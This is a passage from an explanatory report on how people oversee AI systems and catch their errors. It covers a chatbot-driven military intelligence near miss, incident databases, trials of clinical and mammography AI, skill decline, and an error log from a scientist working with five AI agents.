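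Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* details the account that unnamed sources gave CNN. An analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Four sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and found the error. They then called off the operation, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

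Accounts differ on who found the error. Townhall (2026) credits a Special Operations Command analyst, but the post it reproduces, by CNN's Zachary Cohen, credits "officials". In the other accounts, officials also found the error, and the analyst was the person who had used the chatbot. The difference matters for designing safeguards because rechecking one's own work and reviewing a colleague's are separate precautions.

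The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable. The analyst knew that the answer had come from a chatbot, but officers further along the chain saw a familiar document and apparently did not know that AI had helped to write it. The opacity therefore seems to have extended from the AI's reasoning to its involvement. "Automation bias" does not describe the officers' mistake well, because they seem to have been trusting a colleague and an institution.

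Having more time must have helped people catch the mistake. Nobody has published a timetable, but preparing a boarding party takes far longer than the minute the Patriot crew had. The underlying intelligence also still existed, so officials could check it instead of relying on the chatbot's summary. Until the boarding began, they could recall the aircraft with few consequences. The prospect of a confrontation with China may have prompted the second look, though the reason isn't in any of the accounts.

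Without that reason, it is hard to know how reassuring the outcome is. If officials routinely re-examine the evidence before such an operation, a safeguard worked, although very late. But if one person had a doubt and pursued it, the next false report might get through. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

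A notice that AI had helped produce the report might have prompted earlier scrutiny, but general warnings have had little effect in experiments. Attaching the manifest line and the intercepted message that the classification was based on would probably help more. An officer who knew the subject could then compare the evidence with the conclusion in a few minutes.

CNN's sources also said that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying their output. Some intelligence officials said that rapid adoption was putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, and one source said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence services. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started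 A War’* reports that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. This fits the experiments in which beginners followed wrong advice more often than experts, but it is only the sources' impression, and younger analysts may simply use the tools more.

All of this is much less certain than the findings on the Tornado. US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. Other outlets have also changed small details when repeating the story. In Cohen's posts, one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Indian Express attributes the two remarks to different people, which makes them look like independent confirmation.

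### What incident databases add

Researchers also collect many cases, because they cannot tell from one whether a failure is typical. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, launched in November 2020. By October 2025, it had gathered more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses, 279 of them that year. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 200 of these in depth, and Hoffmann used that work to identify six ways AI leads to harm. She then tested these categories on 200 randomly chosen incidents from the database.

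Three of the six categories involve someone who intends harm: systems built to cause it, misuse of other systems, and attacks on them. The other three are *AI failures*, in which the system makes an error or produces biased output; *integration harm*, in which a working system does damage because it does not suit its setting; and *failures of human oversight*, in which someone was supposed to notice the machine's error and overrule it but did not.

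Hoffmann's examples of failed oversight have different causes. In the English test, reviewers perhaps knew too little to judge the voices. In cars with driver assistance, the main problem is attention, because people are bad at passively watching a system for long periods. US investigators found many crashes in which the car had returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. Drivers can't make a real decision in that time, so these cars are also a borderline case of decision support.

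The third example is about goals. NarxCare is software that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Many states require them to consult it before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states law enforcement can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore rely heavily on the scores, and some patients with chronic pain have struggled to get medicines they need. These doctors may follow a score they know is wrong. Better explanations or training in automation bias would not help much, because the pressure comes from outside the consultation.

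Comparing these cases makes it harder to blame any of them on one careless person or one poor product. Hoffmann argues that measures aimed only at the AI model could neglect failures of human oversight. She also warns that nothing reliably corrects users' biases. Explanations have sometimes made over-reliance worse, and she cites research in which people who knew more about AI distrusted its advice too much and made less accurate decisions.

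The boundaries between the categories are less useful for counting failures. Hoffmann classifies at least eleven wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors as AI failures, not failures of oversight. Yet Williams's arrest has much in common with the English test, since software produced a match and people approved it. The software in his case may not even have malfunctioned, because its purpose is to find people who look similar. Hoffmann also treats a court algorithm that overestimated black defendants' risk of reoffending as an AI failure, although one judge admitted that its score had influenced him towards a harsher sentence. She acknowledges that several mechanisms can operate at once. Counting only the entries labelled "human oversight" would therefore miss many failures of joint teams.

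The growth of the database is weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, since more people are using it and more journalists are writing about it. Hoffmann notes that the entries depend on press coverage and over-represent incidents that attract attention. Her random sample does not remove this bias, because she drew it from the same database. The sample supports the claim that the six categories cover the incidents people report, but it cannot show how common each category is in the world.

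### Bad outcomes without a comparison

Investigators usually begin with a case that ended badly or nearly did. This invites hindsight bias and also distorts the picture of how people normally behave.

Suppose the night nurse's dashboard issues 10,000 "low risk" labels, 100 of which are wrong. Nurses accept 90% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones without opening the chart. Of the 40 patients whose wrong labels go unchecked, four are seriously harmed, and the hospital investigates those four cases. In each one, the investigators will find that a nurse accepted a wrong label without checking. They could conclude that nurses on this ward always defer to the dashboard, even though the nurses caught 60 of its 100 errors.

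The nurses also left the chart closed for 8,910 patients whose labels were right. They therefore skipped the chart in all four disasters and in almost 9,000 uneventful decisions. The chance of serious harm after skipping a chart was 4 in 8,950, or about one in 2,200. A hospital needs that figure to decide how much checking to require, but cannot calculate it from the four investigations.

The Defense Science Board did better than most investigators by examining Patriot's successes as well as its failures. But the successes were against ballistic missiles, and the Tornado crew died because of a false symbol for an anti-radiation missile. Readers would need to know how often that symbol appeared during the war, and how often crews held fire, to judge how far crews should have trusted it, but the unclassified summary gives neither number.

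An error rate is even harder to calculate for the near miss involving the Chinese ship. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel used the department's own AI platform within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. Dividing the one reported near miss by that total would not give an error rate, because it is unclear whether the analyst used that platform, most of the prompts probably had nothing to do with military operations, and nobody outside the government knows how many other false answers people caught or acted on.

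An investigation can still establish things that a count cannot. One accident can refute the assumption that an aircraft that does not respond to IFF is an enemy, or that a trained crew will always recognize a false alarm. Investigators can also identify specific weaknesses to fix without knowing how often those weaknesses cause accidents. For example, the cockpit warning that missed some power failures was worth repairing even if the Tornado was the only aircraft it affected.

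### Missing records

How much investigators can establish depends on what the machine recorded and who may see the data. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and it credited the US Army's help for the accuracy of its account. But the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the war's friendly-fire incidents. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* describes the British document as a non-technical account for non-specialists. Outsiders therefore know roughly why the computer misclassified the Tornado, but they cannot test how much tighter the criteria needed to be to exclude it.

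Chatbots raise a further problem because slight changes to a question can change the answer. In the case of the Chinese ship, investigators would need the analyst's exact wording, the documents the chatbot drew on, its answer and the model version. They could then repeat the query, altering one detail at a time, as Karvonen and colleagues did with other language models. Without those records, they cannot tell whether the chatbot misread an item on the manifest, joined two unrelated pieces of intelligence, or followed a suggestion in the analyst's question. A better model might prevent a misreading, but if the question suggested the answer, analysts need training in asking neutral questions.

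Sometimes nobody examines the records until a court requires it. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. It cut many people's hours drastically although their health had not changed, and they complained. Neither the agency nor the supplier found anything wrong until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The software had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and had miscalculated the care of more than 19% of the people in the programme.

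## Trials, field studies and surveys of systems in use

Researchers running a trial follow every patient in it, including the many for whom nothing went wrong, so they can make the comparison that accident investigators cannot. But when they count deaths among tens of thousands of patients, they seldom know what an individual nurse thought when a warning appeared.

### A warning system built on nurses' notes

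Most early-warning systems calculate a patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results, which may change only when the patient is already very ill. CONCERN, developed in a project led by researchers at Columbia University, uses nurses' behaviour instead. Worried nurses tend to check on a patient more often and write more notes than hospital policy requires. The developers trained the software to recognise the charting patterns that come before a deterioration.

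CONCERN rates each patient green, yellow or red every hour, according to the risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours. The rating appears as an icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. It doesn't interrupt them, and they can double-click it to see what the rating is based on.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the CONCERN early warning system for a year at each of two American health systems. They reported the trial in a 2024 preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, and then in *Nature Medicine* (April 2025). They randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units, half to show the system's icons and half to carry on as usual. Randomising whole units meant that nurses on a given ward saw icons for all their patients or for none. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

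| First adverse event | Units with CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (5.5 per 1,000 stays) | 265 (9.5) | −35.6% |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (44.2) | 1,578 (56.6) | −7.5% |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (15.3) | 377 (13.5) | +24.9% |

A one-third fall in the risk of death is a very large effect for an icon on a list. Part of it may come from how the researchers counted deaths. They stopped following each patient at the first adverse event, so a patient who moved to intensive care and died there counted only as a transfer. The units with CONCERN transferred more patients, which would remove some deaths from their total.

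The raw rates put a rough limit on this effect. Transfers rose by about 1.8 per 1,000 stays, while deaths fell by 4.0 per 1,000. Even if all the extra transferred patients had later died, their deaths would explain less than half of the fall.

Patients on units with CONCERN also went home sooner, after an average of 157.9 hours compared with 172.7. This 8.6% reduction matches the adjusted ratio of 0.914 in the preprint but not the 11.2% that Rossetti and colleagues give in their summary. They found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or 30-day readmissions.

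Rossetti and colleagues think that earlier transfers gave staff time to treat patients before they collapsed. The trial is consistent with this but cannot confirm it. A red icon may have alerted a doctor who had not looked at the patient, or strengthened the case of a nurse who was already asking for help. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* leans towards the second explanation, noting that concerns a nurse enters in the record may not lead to immediate action. If that explanation is right, the system mainly corrected a failure of communication. In the fictional night nurse's case, by contrast, nobody on the ward had noticed the trend.

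CONCERN might not have helped the night nurse. Its ratings depend on what nurses write down, and a nurse with too many patients may write very little. The software could then show green because the nurse was too busy to record any concerns. A doctor who took the green icon as a second opinion would be mistaking a lack of notes for a sign that the patient was well. The trial's average result suggests that the benefits outweighed any errors of this kind, but it cannot show how many there were.

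### Two ways to share the reading of mammograms

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, they and a senior colleague decide at a consensus conference whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when 12 screening sites added an AI system. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara, which makes the system, helped run the study.

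The AI tagged a little over half of the mammograms as "normal" because it rated them clearly unsuspicious. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The safety net raised an alert only after the radiologist had read one of these mammograms and judged it unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted a second look. Radiologists therefore formed their own view before seeing the warning, which researchers have proposed as a way to limit anchoring.

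After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance, so the extra cancers did not come from recalling more women.

The adjustment matters a great deal here because radiologists decided for each examination whether to open it in the AI's viewer, so nobody assigned women to the two groups. Some radiologists used the viewer to read the examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their old software for the rest, including those the safety net covered. They switched because, for much of the study, the AI's viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and marks made in one program did not display properly in another, which was awkward at consensus conferences.

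As a result, the safety net had no chance to alert radiologists in many of the cases where it could have helped. The AI rated every mammogram in the background, and of the 7,099 that met the threshold for an alert, 3,140 had been read by both radiologists without the AI. A laboratory experiment would have missed this, since participants use the software they are given. The researchers learned of the habit from conversations with users and had to replace their planned analysis. Their checks suggest that the new analysis removed the bias, but it still relies on assumptions that a randomised trial does not need.

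A "normal" tag might also make radiologists less careful. The AI rated the mammograms in both groups, so the published counts allow a rough test. Among examinations the AI rated normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group (20 in all) and 23 per 100,000 in the control group (25 in all). The lower rate in the AI group could mean that the tag led radiologists to miss cancers. However, radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus conference, which would be surprising if those using the AI were checking them less carefully.

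These numbers are small, and some of the control group's radiologists had seen the AI's worklist before they switched programs. If the tag caused the whole difference, it would account for about 16 missed cancers in the AI group. Radiologists in that group diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert, so the AI's benefit would still have outweighed this harm.

The Swedish trial MASAI gave the AI a larger role. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious findings for radiologists and scored each mammogram for risk, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that, between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to this arrangement and 52,872 to standard reading by two radiologists. Random assignment removes the problem that the German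 researchers had to correct for.

In the Swedish arrangement, one AI error can weaken two safeguards. If the AI gives a woman with cancer a low score, it is unlikely to mark the tumour, and the low score also means that no second radiologist reads her scan. The best test of whether this happens often is the number of *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment.

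Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's interval cancer rates in *The Lancet*, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026), or about 82 women compared with 93. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and it did, but the result does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. It is still reassuring, because earlier results from the same trial showed a 44% reduction in the work of reading mammograms, as summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

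Those earlier results also showed a 29% increase in cancers found at screening. epocrates reports that sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Combined with the interval cancer rates, these percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Radiologists using AI therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed before the next screening.

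Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. The same doubt applies in Germany, where much of the increase was in *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct and sometimes never do. Radiologists found 1.4 such cases per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without. Treating a harmless growth is also a kind of error, but researchers who count every detected cancer as a success will record it as a benefit.

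Good results at one set of clinics may not carry over to another without adjustment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system detected more cancers than the first radiologist had. Researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough that they had to reset the threshold at which the system flagged a mammogram. A hospital that skipped this step would have a latent failure in place before any radiologist used the system.

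### Alerts that clinicians reject

In PRAIM, the safety net showed its alert in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 of them and rejected it in the other 1,156 (52%). Of the women whose alerts they accepted, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer.

Nobody yet knows whether dismissing so many alerts was good judgement or under-reliance on the AI. Women whose alerts the radiologists dismissed usually had no further tests, so any cancers among them will appear only later. If almost none of these women had cancer, the radiologists spared over a thousand of them needless worry, but if one in 20 did, they dismissed alerts for 58 women with cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out how many had cancer.

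Hospitals widely use software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Critics often cite the share of alerts that staff ignore, but that share does not show how many of the ignored alerts were correct. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts, 100 of them for patients who have sepsis, and staff ignore 800. Staff may have acted on all 100 correct alerts, in which case the 800 they ignored were all false alarms. If they instead ignored alerts at random, about 80 of the ignored alerts were for patients with sepsis.

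A log of alerts also may not show why a nurse did not act on one. The nurse may have missed the alert, disagreed with it, or already started treatment. The nurse may also have been interrupted on the way to the patient and forgotten the alert, which would be a lapse. Only missing the alert and forgetting it are failures of attention, and better training in how the algorithm works would not prevent either.

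In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, describes a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The hospital's protocol called for giving fluids quickly after such an alert. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. He refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

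A record of that shift might show only that a nurse had not followed a sepsis alert. The alert may have been correct, since a patient can have both sepsis and failing kidneys. The danger came from a protocol that prescribed the same treatment for every alert. Hart knew enough to object, but he had to defy a colleague to do so, and some nurses in his position would have given the fluids.

Responding to every alert also has drawbacks. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to assess each one at the bedside, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. His figure is an estimate, and his employer says it tests and monitors its systems rigorously. But the policy he describes would keep the share of ignored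 alerts close to zero, and it might make other patients less safe.

At UC Davis Health in California, nurses tried a chest-worn sensor that tracked vital signs and sent alerts when they changed. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said that the alerts were too vague to act on and that nurses usually noticed very sick patients before the device did. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying it had no clear advantage over existing monitors. Someone who looked only at the nurses' responses might have concluded that they were resisting new technology.

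### Skill after the machine arrives

These trials measured the benefits of AI while people were using it. Regular use might also change what people can do without it, which matters when the system fails or a doctor moves to a clinic that has none. PRAIM covered an early period of AI use, and Eisemann and colleagues expect that radiologists' behaviour could change as they become more familiar with it.

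A Polish study of colonoscopy, published in 2025, brought this worry to wide attention. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths that could turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after their centres introduced it. Doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients in the later examinations.

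This before-and-after design rightly measures performance without help, but other things can change between the two periods. In an invented example, doctors find growths in 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones. If half of the patients are older, the detection rate is 20%. If doctors then start using AI for more of the older patients, so that only 30% of those they examine without it are older, the rate without AI falls to 16%, even though the doctors are as skilled as before.

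Heavier workloads or changes in who performs the examinations could have a similar effect. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age, but not for a doctor's unrecorded reason for leaving the AI off. A stronger study would give AI to a randomly chosen half of the doctors for several months and then have everyone work without it.

Even a real decline could have more than one explanation. Doctors might have lost some of their knowledge of how to recognise growths. Or their attention might have changed, because they got used to waiting for the AI to draw a box and searched the screen less actively. Practice without AI would be a sensible remedy for both, but the change in attention might fade much sooner once the boxes disappear.

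Air traffic controllers report something similar. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Britain, the rest of Europe, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates for a doctorate in aviation law, and summarised the results on allAfrica. They described complacency, over-reliance and declining manual skills. They also said that their workload rose when the automation failed, which may be when they most need the manual skills that have declined.

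Most respondents said their automated systems did not work together properly and that they used workarounds, some of which had led to aircraft flying too close together. Respondents said they did not trust AI to do their work, yet none knew how their own organisations were already using it, and controllers can't form a useful mental model of a system they don't know is there.

Hendrikse's summary gives no percentages for complacency or lost skill, and a survey can only record what people notice about themselves. Complacent controllers may be the least likely to report it, while others may blame automation for ordinary rustiness. She did the research in response to a rise in South African aviation incidents, including a 69% increase in general aviation accidents in 2021–2022 over the previous year. Air travel was recovering from the pandemic at the time, so little can be concluded about automation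 from that figure.

### A scientist and five AI agents

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) recorded who made each error and who noticed it, which none of the studies so far did. They studied an unusual team of one scientist and five AI agents at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, working at a synchrotron, a machine that produces very intense X-rays. The team mapped how tiny rods had arranged themselves on thin films. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and passed tasks to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next, and wrote reports and drew plots.

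The team went beyond decision support, but the scientist set the goals, approved changes, and had to judge the agents' claims much as a doctor judges a recommendation. Over three sessions and more than 50 hours, the software saved every message among the scientist and the agents. AI models then identified 392 corrections in these messages, in which someone showed that an earlier claim or action was wrong. For 356 of these, the models also identified who had introduced the error.

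| Who made the error | Errors | Caught by the one who made it | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by a specialist agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | – | 14 | 5 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 | 27 | – | 75 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 | 26 | 66 | 14 (another specialist) |

These totals combine the three sessions. Depending on the session, the scientist caught 12% to 26% of the specialists' errors and 5% to 23% of the lead agent's.

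The scientist's own errors were mostly slips, misread status and inaccurate estimates. Once the scientist gave the wrong data folder, and once a value that was off by a factor of ten. Another time the scientist said that the team had collected no data yet, but the lead agent pointed to files on the disk. An agent can check claims like these against a file or a calculation almost immediately, which may be why agents caught 19 of the 21 errors.

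The scientist often caught a different kind of error. In the third session, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent checked the setting and confirmed that it was in place. But the scientist looked at a plot of the results and saw that the points still lay on a grid with a spacing of 0.05 mm. The setting was correct but had no effect because of a fault in the program that chose the positions.

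The scientist also noticed that measurements had drifted towards the wrong one of two crystal structures, and that the analysis had fitted orientations to images with no real peak. The scientist relied on plots drawn by the reporting agent to catch many of these errors. A graph of heart rates would have given the night nurse a similarly easy check.

The log contains only errors that somebody eventually caught, so the percentages can overstate the share of all errors that the scientist detected. The scientist caught 53 of the agents' 335 known errors, or 16%. If the agents made another 100 that nobody noticed, the true figure would be 12%. A low share does not necessarily mean poor monitoring, because an agent that corrects a colleague within seconds leaves nothing for the scientist to find.

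In each session, 59% to 68% of corrections involved at least two participants in making, catching or fixing the error. That supports judging the team as a unit, though it doesn't mean the scientist took part in most of them. Two or more agents were involved in 40% to 55% of all corrections. Around a third or more of the corrections in each session needed no repair because the only error was someone's mistaken belief.

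The second session suggests that design can produce errors that look like forgetfulness. The lead agent could hold only a fifth as much text in its working memory as in the other two sessions, and the software condensed the conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others. The specialists caught 59% of the lead agent's errors in that session, many of them wrong statements about the specialists' own programs, while the scientist caught 5%. Luthra and colleagues suggest the smaller memory as a possible reason, but only one session had it, so they cannot separate its effect from that of differences in the work.

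The log also shows that between 52% and 62% of the scientist's decisions drew on someone else's idea or evidence, most often a proposal from the lead agent. The scientist decided what to do, but often chose among options an agent had proposed. The log cannot show whether the scientist would have thought of a better option alone, or how carefully the scientist considered a proposal before typing "yes".

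Some of the classification is uncertain. An Anthropic model labelled the messages of a team that also ran on Anthropic's models. Two OpenAI models reviewed every correction and upheld 84% and 79% of the chains recording who made, caught and fixed each error, and a human reviewer upheld 18 of 21. Disagreements of that size would not change the main pattern. A larger limitation is that the study followed one expert, who worked at one instrument and knew that the team was part of a research project. A less experienced scientist might have made more errors, and might have trusted the plots less or the agents more.

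### Whom managers blame

Most workplaces keep no such log, so managers have much less information when they decide who should answer for a serious error. Researchers at the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI agent makes a consequential mistake. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter named the employee using the agent, and similar shares named that employee's manager and the company's risk team. Around 10% blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

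Only a quarter of these leaders would blame the user first. Research on human error might lead one to expect a larger share, although people can be more generous in a survey than after a serious failure. The survey measured opinions about responsibility and did not examine the causes of actual mistakes.

An executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, described a case that shows why the answers differ. An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails. A mistake in the instructions caused the AI to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee wrote the instructions, but somebody else had given the agent access to the customer list, and apparently nobody had limited how many messages it could send before a person checked one.
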